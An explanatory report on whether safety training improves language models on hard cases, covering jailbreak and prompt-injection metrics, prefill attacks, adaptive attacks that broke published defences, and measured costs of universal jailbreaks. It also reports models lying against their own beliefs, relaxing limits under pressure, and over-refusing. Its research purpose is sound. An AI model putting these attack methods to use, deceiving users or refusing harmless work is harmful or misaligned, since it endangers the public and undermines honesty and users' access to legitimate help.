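# Do gains from safety training hold on the hardest cases, or only on easy ones?

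## What makes a case hard, and how safety gains are measured

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, resist manipulation and answer honestly. It follows pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. After pretraining alone, a model will continue almost any text it receives, including a request for help with a crime, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train it further before releasing it. They then test the model and publish the scores, usually in a technical document called a system card.

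Scores on these tests have risen, but a score does not show which inputs account for the rise. A model whose failure rate on harmful requests falls from one in five to one in ten may have improved on difficult requests, or only on simple ones. This matters because people who want harmful help keep trying different requests until one works, rather than sending average ones.

### Training a model to refuse, resist and answer honestly

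In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, developers collect prompts, pair each one with a response they want, and train the model to produce that response. Suppose a user asks for a forged doctor's note to get a day off work. The paired response would be a polite refusal, perhaps with an offer to help write an honest request for leave.

In learning from feedback, people or an AI model compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, then makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, describe human and AI feedback as the standard way to make models less willing to comply with harmful requests. Developers can also build written rules into training. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) mentions two examples. In one, a model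 uses a list of principles, its "constitution", to criticise and revise its own answers. In the other, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a reward model that penalised breaches of explicit rules.

A capable model gives safer answers if it reads the safety policy first. But the policy is long, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that including it every time slows the model down and that the model can still miss the relevant rule. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, teaches the model the policy during training instead. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the steps. Developers attach the relevant rules to a training prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult them before it answers. They record its reasoning and its answer, and a second model with access to the rules filters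 out the unsafe examples. They then train on the remaining examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to reason from the policy without seeing it. A round of reinforcement learning follows.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI changed the reward used in that last round. Under refusal training, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. Under their method, one grader scores the response for safety, *s*, and another for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product *h* × *s*. In the doctor's note example, with invented numbers, a convincing forgery might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so its reward might be 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while a refusal that explains how to ask an employer for leave might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.

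Developers also train models on attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company ran an automated attacker, GPT-Red, against its models and trained Astra, its flagship model in September 2026, to withstand the hostile instructions GPT-Red produced.

A product has other defences besides the model's training. OpenAI's *path to astra* lists the refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of misuse. External safeguards, such as classifiers and filters, can stop a harmful answer that the model would otherwise have given, so a test of safety training has to exclude them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic do this in their main refusal tests.

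### Scoring refusal, robustness and honesty

A refusal test needs a list of harmful requests and a grader, which is often another model. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) reports whether a model avoided output that the company's policy forbids and whether it complied with benign requests. Without the second measure, a model could score perfectly by refusing everything. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a model will not explain what a doctor's note normally contains. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers to eight public benchmarks from up to 192 models. Models that did well on two of the benchmarks for refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on the over-refusal benchmark, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

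Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without extra instructions, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. On Anthropic's consumer website, where a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) adds safety guidance, it gave a harmless response to 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the benign ones. The results also depend on how strictly responses are graded. Anthropic grades conservatively, so a response that turned down the explicit request but then drifted into related practical detail could count as a failure, even if it discouraged the harmful act.

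Robustness is the same behaviour under attack. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's training. A prompt injection is a hostile instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which can be computed in two ways. Suppose testers try 10 harmful requests 20 times each, and 8 of the 200 attempts succeed, two on each of four requests. The ASR is 4% if it counts successful attempts, or 40% if it counts requests on which at least one attempt worked, which researchers write as ASR@20. Some developers instead report the share of attacks that the model withstood. On its set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

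An average over all the techniques in a test will look good if most of them are weak, however well the strong ones work. OpenAI therefore scores the model on one academic benchmark against only the most effective tenth of the techniques for each prompt.

One of the two failures that honesty tests measure is a wrong answer where the model could have said that it did not know. AA-Omniscience is a set of factual questions on 41 topics that a model must answer without looking anything up. A grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and Anthropic reports the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones. This net score can stay level even when a model's behaviour changes. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, but its net score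 was nearly the same.

In the other failure, the model asserts something that contradicts its own stated belief. The MASK test elicits a model's beliefs and checks whether it will assert the opposite under pressure from a user or a system prompt. Mythos 5.1 did worse on it than Anthropic's other recent models. When steered by a system prompt, it would write that the moon landing was a hoax. Its reasoning recorded that the request looked low in harm and that the claim was false, so more knowledge would not have helped.

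### Four meanings of "hard"

A hard case is an input on which a model is likely to behave unsafely or dishonestly. Inputs can be hard for different reasons.

In the most literal sense, a prompt is hard if the model often fails when it receives that prompt repeatedly. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and compliance on the next. If the model writes the forged doctor's note in 6 of 64 tries, the prompt has a harmful rate of 6/64, or about 9%. Gupta and colleagues measured difficulty this way for 5,000 harmful prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks. They drew 64 responses to each prompt from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had three safety classifiers vote on every response. More than half of the prompts, 2,607, never produced a harmful response, 2,388 sometimes did, and only 5 always did. About seven in ten of all the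 prompts, including those that never failed, produced a harmful response in at most 3 of 64 tries.

The upper half of that middle group contains the recurring failures. These 1,194 prompts, just under a quarter of the sample, each drew at least 6 harmful responses in 64. A tester who asks only once will miss many of them, since a prompt with a harmful rate of 9% gets a safe response about nine times in ten. The rate also depends on the model. When Gupta and colleagues put the same 5,000 prompts to a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 2,504 never drew a harmful response and 8 always did.

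A request that is easy by that measure may become hard when the attacker is stronger or more persistent. The model may refuse the plain request for a forged note every time, but a determined user will then put it in a story, claim a respectable purpose, or start again after each refusal. An attack is static if the attacker fixes it in advance, and adaptive if the attacker revises it in response to what the model or its defences do.

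OpenAI tested Astra against both static and adaptive attacks. In the static test, it ran Astra on a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, to check whether Astra could also resist attackers it hadn't trained against. In the adaptive test, attackers read the model's replies and changed their approach over several turns. OpenAI counted the model as successful at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Persistence within a single conversation can be enough to weaken a model's safeguards. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, a Claude model plays a user who gradually steers towards a harmful goal, and reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

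Suppose instead that the user asks for a doctor's note template and gives no reason. The user might be a receptionist at a new clinic, a teacher who needs a prop for a school play, or the same employee as before. This request is borderline, and it is hard to decide what a good response would be. Yuan and colleagues call such requests dual-use and argue that refusal training is brittle on them because it teaches a model to react to the intent that a prompt suggests. They asked o3 two versions of a technical question about setting off firework material. The model fully answered the neutrally worded version and refused the more suspicious-sounding one, although the same information would answer both.

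The test in OpenAI's revised policy is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm. A general description of what such notes contain would probably pass, but a finished note in the name of a real clinic would not. Graders face the same uncertainty as models. Yuan and colleagues concede that their classifier labelled some arguably dual-use prompts malicious. Sometimes the intent is clear only from a whole conversation, and OpenAI has tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals it.

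For honesty, the hard case is a factual question beyond the model's knowledge. For example, a user might ask for the name of the first doctor to practise in a small fishing village, a subject the training data may not cover. Nobody is attacking the model, and the user's purpose is clear. The honest response is abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting to not knowing. A model that fails typically gives a plausible name instead. To find inputs that invite factual errors, OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged one. It then checks whether a new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the flagged one.

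Papers on repeated attacks use "hard" in the opposite sense, for harmful requests on which attacks rarely succeed. These are easy cases for the model, so "resistant prompt" is a less misleading name. A reader who misses the reversal could take a low attack success rate on "hard" prompts as a sign that the model does well where it is weakest, when the rate covers the requests it already handles best.

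### Why an average leaves the question open

On a test with 90 easy prompts and 10 hard ones, a model might fail 9 easy prompts and all 10 hard ones before training, for a total of 19 failures. If it fails 10 prompts after training, it could now pass every easy prompt and still fail every hard one, or it could still fail 9 easy prompts and now fail only one hard one.

| | Failures on 90 easy prompts | Failures on 10 hard prompts | Total |
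|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| After, if only the easy prompts improved | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| After, if only the hard prompts improved | 9 | 1 | 10 |

In the middle row, failures have fallen by almost half, but every hard prompt still fails. The size of the overall drop also depends on the mix of easy and hard prompts. If *w* is the share of hard prompts in a test, the overall failure rate is (1 − *w*) times the rate on easy prompts plus *w* times the rate on hard ones. On a test with 50 prompts of each kind, the middle row's model would go from 55 failures to 50, a drop of about a tenth, even though training had the same effect on the model.

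Many items in public safety benchmarks get the same result from nearly every model, either a pass or a fail, according to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who estimate an item's difficulty statistically from the models' answers. A gap between two averages can come mostly from one part of a test. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was almost two percentage points below Claude Opus 5's, and Anthropic traced most of the gap to a single policy area, illegal substances.

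Developers have responded by building tests from hard cases alone. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks because the earlier standard tests had become relatively saturated, meaning nearly all models scored close to the maximum. It built the new set around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. This removes easy prompts from the average, but it defines hardness by the failures of older models, and a new model may fail on other cases that nobody has collected yet.

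Published results can be read in three ways. Safety gains may fall mainly on easy inputs, so that training removes occasional slips but new models still fail on the cases that earlier models failed on. Hard attacks may now take more effort, so that an attacker who once needed a handful of attempts needs hundreds, or days of skilled work, even if something still succeeds in the end. Or current tests may be unable to show whether hard cases have improved, because the easy tests are saturated and the hard ones change too much between models for a fair comparison. These readings are not the positions of organised schools, and more than one could be true, since training might make jailbreaks much harder and do little for questions that a model cannot answer.

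## The case that gains fall mainly on easy inputs

Safety training may teach a model to recognise the attacks and phrasings in its training data, and little else. Scores would then rise on any test that reuses them, but an attacker who is free to try something new would still succeed. In the doctor's note example, the model might refuse every request that contains the word "forged" but help an employee who asks it to recreate a certificate from a clinic the employee never visited.

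If gains fall mainly on easy inputs, the same model should do much better on static tests than on adaptive ones. Researchers have repeatedly found this gap and have proposed two mechanisms that could produce it.

### Training that covers too few kinds of input

During pretraining, a model learns to handle many languages, formats and codes. Safety training uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples. As a result, the model may understand an input unlike anything safety training covered and follow the instruction in it. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called this "mismatched generalization". They also described "competing objectives", which arise because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction.

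Wei and colleagues tried 30 attack methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety testing. When they asked plainly, GPT-4 gave a forbidden answer to 3% of the requests and Claude to none. Claude withstood every role-play attack, including one that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the requests. There was some evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically against harmful role play, and under these attacks Claude refused even a harmless control request. Yet one combination of simple techniques worked on Claude for 84% of the requests, although none of those techniques worked for more than 38% on its own. For every model and every request, at least one of the attacks succeeded. Reaching this 100% required only pooling static attacks, not revising them in response to the model, although Wei and colleagues call the pool an adaptive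 attack.

Greater capability made some attacks possible. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests written in a particular encoding, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could read them and gave a forbidden answer to 34%. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves, because safety training must also cover each new ability. These models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies it to attacks that combine several techniques the model can resist individually.

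In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026), who work at the data company Labelbox, tested how wording affects models' responses to harmful requests. They took requests from two widely used public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and had a language model rewrite them without openly alarming words while keeping the intent and details. A second model judged whether each reply was both unsafe and practical. Across ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the average share of requests that drew such a reply rose from 3.86% to 87.54% for AdvBench and from 10.55% to 79.10% for HarmBench. Golchin and Wetter also found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were nearly identical to another request in the set. A model can therefore do well on AdvBench by learning a fairly small number of phrasings.

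Besides removing alarming words, the rewriting moved real people and institutions into invented settings such as a game world, which disguises the intent as well as the vocabulary. Some of the rewritten requests may be closer to borderline cases, where even a careful human reader would hesitate. The experiment can't distinguish a model that reacts to keywords from one that considers intent but is easily misled about it. In either case, the original scores were a poor guide to how these models treat the same request in politer language.

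Reliance on wording would also explain some over-refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models learn "refusal triggers", which are any cues in the training requests that come to elicit a refusal. Because harmful requests also contain many harmless words and constructions, the model learns to refuse in response to those too. A model that relies on these cues could therefore refuse a harmless request that contains one and answer a harmful request that doesn't.

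### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examines models' replies rather than the requests. A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given 330 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues also tested the base version of the model, which had no safety training, and wrote a refusal phrase at the start of its reply. Without the phrase, 68.6% of the base model's replies were harmful. With the most effective phrase, only 2.1% were. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could succeed on ordinary tests just by teaching it to begin one.

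A little probability shows why this is fragile. Let *h* be a harmful reply to a request *x*, and let *h*₁ be its first token. Then

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before training a model produces the first token of a harmful reply with a probability of 0.5, and the rest follows with a probability of 0.9. The full reply then has a probability of 0.45. Training that cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second alone lowers the total to 0.0009, and the model looks safe. But if an attacker gets the first token in place some other way, the rest of the harmful reply still follows with a probability of 0.9.

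Qi and colleagues found much the same in real models. They compared versions of Llama-2 and Google's Gemma with and without safety training, and found that the two versions' predictions on harmful replies differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful reply, and in 57.0% when given the first 40. Ordinary training does little to correct this, because human writers don't produce examples that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

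Qi and colleagues built 256 of the missing examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal, and trained the model to switch to the refusal after as many as 100 tokens of the harmful reply. When the first five tokens of a harmful reply were supplied, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model also became better at resisting an attack that the new examples did not contain, in which a program searches for text to append to the request. The ASR for that attack fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. This counts against the strongest version of the sceptical view, because the training carried over to a different kind of attack, although that attack still succeeded on nearly one in five requests.

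More recent models have the same weakness. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, supplied several open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 25 tokens of a harmful reply, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from almost 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens. Models trained on recovery examples failed further into the reply. With 500 tokens supplied, a version of Gemma 2 trained this way refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the original refused almost none.

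Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply. A simple classifier could then tell from the model's internal state whether the text was harmful, with more than 99.5% accuracy. Inserting the marker also caused many models to stop and refuse. The models were therefore better at detecting harm than at acting on it, because training had tied refusal to one position in the reply.

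Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation for why training concentrates on the opening of a refusal. A model learns little from a token it already predicts with confidence, and after "I cannot help with" the rest of a refusal is fairly predictable. They prove that if the model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the training signal at that position is smaller than *C*√(2ε), where *C* is a constant. With ε = 0.02 the limit is 0.2*C*, so the later tokens hardly change the model. But the probabilities they measured in two Llama models rose only to around 0.5 after the opening, and at ε = 0.5 the limit is *C*, which does not rule out a large training signal. Lyu and colleagues present these measurements as a softer version of the idealised case in the theorem. They also show that a short harmful passage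 can redirect a reply even after a long stretch of refusal, so making refusals longer or deeper would not be a complete fix.

How shallow the result is depends partly on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training schedule with a standard method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Averaged over three models, the staged schedule suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe reply. Still, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls genuinely deep safety training an open challenge. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) lists studies that trace refusal to very small parts of a model, in one case a single neuron. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that such findings come from selected models and do not show that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end. Supplying the start of a reply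 requires open weights or a developer interface that allows it, so these figures don't measure the risk from ordinary users of a chat product.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The most thorough comparison of static and adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using methods chosen and tuned for each one. Most of the defences had an ASR near zero in their original evaluations. The paper appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference.

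Their automated attacks all run in a loop. A program proposes candidate attacks, scores the results, and uses the most promising candidates to propose better ones. In the version they used most, a language model rewrites earlier attempts based on the target's responses, using up to 800 queries per scenario. Another version trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning, and a third uses the target's gradients.

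Only three of the twelve defences train the model to resist attacks. Three others change the prompt, for instance by marking which text to trust or repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Four are filters, separate classifiers that inspect the model's inputs or outputs. The last two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. MELON, for example, runs an agent a second time with a different task and flags any action the agent repeats.

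| Defence | Type | ASR, static attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Training | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | – | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | – | 98% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
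| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | – | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% |

Eight of the rows come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks and meets hostile instructions in its emails and files. The ASR on this benchmark is the share of scenarios in which the attack worked. Seven of the eight defences protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other, MetaSecAlign, is itself a model. Dashes mark defences that Nasr and colleagues tested on other benchmarks, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. With no defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ASR of 30% under the static attack and 100% under the adaptive one.

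Of the three trained defences, MetaSecAlign shows the gap best. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare all three defences with early work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of manipulated images failed as soon as attackers made new ones. Generating new attacks against the current model throughout training did help, but it protected the classifiers only against the kinds of attack used. The filters have a similar history, since most are small classifiers trained on known attacks. However, they fail for different reasons, and their results are not evidence of what safety training does inside a model.

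Human testers did better than the programs. More than 500 people joined an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every defence they faced. On the 29 scenarios that both humans and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat overstates the humans' advantage, because it counts hundreds of people as a single attacker and gives the search only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

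Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already found something similar on a smaller scale. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they bypassed all eight defences they tried, with an attack success rate consistently above 50%. The software developer Simon Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), doubted that reliable defences would arrive soon. He recommended a rule from Meta that limits what an agent can do without supervision. For example, an agent that reads untrusted material and has access to private data should not also be able to send messages out.

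### Frontier models over fifteen rounds

Most of those defences were add-ons or modified open models. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), published at the machine learning conference ICML, tested three commercial models with their developers' safety training: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a model does a job, such as assessing a supplier or handling customer messages, while an attacking model tries to make it break a rule. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies, but the defender starts each round with no record of the previous ones. Each of the three models played both roles, in 945 contests overall.

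| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Each percentage is the share of contests the attacker had won by that round. A test that stopped after one round would have found 3 of the 108 successes, and the total was still rising at round 15. The final figures differ slightly between versions of the paper. Jain and colleagues give a range of 8.3% to 19.0% in the conference abstract.

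The attackers needed to learn from their earlier attempts. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. An attacker that also had 15 attempts but no memory of them won none. The successful attacks were also fairly specific to their targets. When Jain and colleagues replayed winning sequences against the model they had originally worked on, they succeeded 67.2% of the time, compared with 11.8% against the other two models. A fixed test built from one model's failures may therefore miss most of another model's failures.

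Even after 15 rounds, the models resisted attack in 83% to 92% of contests, a much better result than for the twelve defences. But the two studies used different tasks, and 15 rounds is far fewer than 800 queries, so the contrast doesn't prove that commercial training works better. The attackers may also have been weaker than skilled humans, since commercial models sometimes refuse to write attacks.

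The remaining failures were concentrated in a few scenarios. Six of the 21 scenarios produced no successful attacks, while Opus lost 9 of its 15 contests in a scenario about protecting a password, more than a third of all its losses. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each lost one contest there. Gemini was weakest in a scenario where the attacker falsely claimed authority, and in a larger follow-up it lost 47 of 60 contests while Opus lost none. Each model has a low average failure rate but fails most of the time on a few inputs, as we would expect if gains fall mainly on easy inputs.

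One fix that Jain and colleagues tried fits this view less well. They added a paragraph telling the defender to trust its original task over later additions that contradict it, and let the attackers adapt as before. Gemini's losses in the false-authority scenario fell from 13 out of 15 to none, while Opus's losses in the password scenario fell only from 12 out of 15 to 10. The fix was a prompt rather than training, but it removed one of Gemini's worst failures under adaptive attack.

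### From a successful attack to a claim about easy inputs

A high ASR under adaptive attack shows that most requests have at least one working attack, but training may still have improved the hard inputs. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 difficult ways of asking for the forged doctor's note work before training and 5 work afterwards. Training has fixed 99% of the hard cases that used to succeed, but an attacker who can keep trying until something works will score 100% both times. If that attacker picked phrasings at random, they would need about 2 attempts before training and well over 100 afterwards. To show that gains fall mainly on easy inputs, researchers would have to measure failure rates on the same hard inputs before and after training, and most of the studies above did not.

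The trained defences were also research prototypes. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how frontier developers train against attacks, but OpenAI uses GPT-Red to attack its own models and supply training material. This seems closer to the approach that worked for image classifiers than to training on a fixed collection of attacks. Nasr and colleagues also tested GPT-5 Mini, a smaller commercial model, and the results give some idea of what such training can achieve. With no added defence, the static AgentDojo attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, and the adaptive search worked in 75% of scenarios, compared with 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median successful search took 58 queries, compared with 13 for Gemini. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would raise the 75% figure, and differences in ability between the two models may explain part of the gap.

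The cleanest comparison is between Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, which is the same model with further training against prompt injection. The training cut the attack success rate from 35% to 5% under the static attack, but only from 100% to 96% under the adaptive search. It did make the adaptive search take longer. Leaving out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, the median number of queries needed for a first success rose from 14 to 37, a factor of about 2.6.

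Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power, as security researchers usually do, and argue that a defence should not count as secure if it can be broken with a day's work on ordinary hardware. That is the right standard for protecting a company's email against a determined intruder, for whom 37 automated queries are no obstacle. It is a poor standard for judging whether training had any effect on difficult inputs, which they did not set out to measure, because a model that breaks after 14 queries would score nearly the same as one that breaks after 14,000.

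## The case that hard attacks have become more costly

Defenders of safety training can reply to Nasr and colleagues that nobody should expect an unbreakable model. They can argue that the training should be judged by whether breaking a model now takes more attempts, computing power or skilled labour, for expert attackers as well as casual ones. For some models and some kinds of harm, it now takes more for both groups.

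Making an attack harder stops an attacker only if the effort required exceeds what the output is worth to them. An employee who wants a forged doctor's note will soon give up, since forging one by hand is quicker. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may be willing to spend weeks, but delaying them still has some value. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests leading models, points out that building a model with any given ability quickly gets cheaper. Dangerous abilities will therefore spread sooner or later to models with weak defences. Until then, strong defences on the leading models give governments and companies time to prepare.

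Attacks can also take more effort as the task gets longer. A serious cyberattack takes an AI agent dozens to hundreds of turns, and OpenAI argues in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the attacker's effort grows exponentially if every turn needs a separate jailbreak. As an invented example, if each of 50 turns has a 0.9 probability of getting past the safeguards, the whole run succeeds with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the attacker needs nearly 200 runs on average. But this assumes that one refusal ruins the run. An attacker who can retry a failed turn needs only about 50/0.9, or 56, turns on average, so the effort grows in proportion to the length of the task. Account bans make retries riskier, but they don't make the effort grow exponentially.

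An attacker can avoid the problem with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests. OpenAI and AISI both focus on finding these jailbreaks.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert red-teamer (a tester who plays the attacker) looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each system answer most requests for help with biological misuse. This took 10 minutes on the first system, because a publicly known technique still worked. It took more than seven hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long, and the red-teamer had to invent a new technique.

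The two finished attacks worked about equally well, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. This comparison is more informative than most attack success rates because AISI measured the effort needed to reach a given result. A test with a fixed number of attempts can't distinguish between two models that both fail.

Both models did break, however, and AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Attackers also need to spend the seven hours only once. They can then reuse the jailbreak for other harmful requests with almost no extra effort, and pass it to people who could never have found it. The protection those seven hours provide therefore depends on how quickly the developer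 finds and blocks the jailbreak.

Two models are a small sample, and AISI's researchers regard attack time as a rough measure. Attack time depends on who is attacking and what they already know. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that a compliant answer may be inaccurate or useless to a novice, so a jailbreak is not necessarily dangerous.

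### Timings and prices from 2026

AISI's more recent timings are for cyberattacks. In spring 2026 its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks that the model carried out as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

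GPT-5.6 followed in the summer, and AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to its launch. AISI's researchers often needed only hours, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expected to find more like them. Unlike real attackers, the testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that monitored the conversation, and they could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each message. An outsider would probably have needed longer, so the times can't show whether GPT-5.6 was harder to break than GPT-5.5.

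Automation makes expert hours harder to interpret as a measure of an attack's cost. For *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a reporter watched AISI's red team at work. When an unnamed system refused a dangerous request, the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. AISI had announced in February 2026 an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does the searching, human hours may fall even as the total cost rises, because the attacker also pays for computing time and queries.

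*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into their basic components, built a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. For Grok 4.5, the estimated cost with the toolkit was $58 for an attack that worked in every domain, or $24 for cyber alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

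GPT-5.6 resisted FAR.AI's toolkit, but AISI's experts broke its safeguards within hours. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound. The results are compatible because FAR.AI modelled a low-effort attacker who recombines known tricks, while AISI employs people who invent new ones with inside information. FAR.AI also found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. A price therefore applies only to a particular kind of attacker, and it seems to have risen more reliably for casual attackers than for experts.

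Defenders got a better result in September. Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-6 Astra and its safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them.

### Effort matters more than capability

Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, argues in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that models have become harder to jailbreak mainly because of targeted work by companies, such as extra training against attacks and separate classifiers around the model. Davies sees little sign that smarter models recognize attempted misuse on their own, as many researchers once hoped they would.

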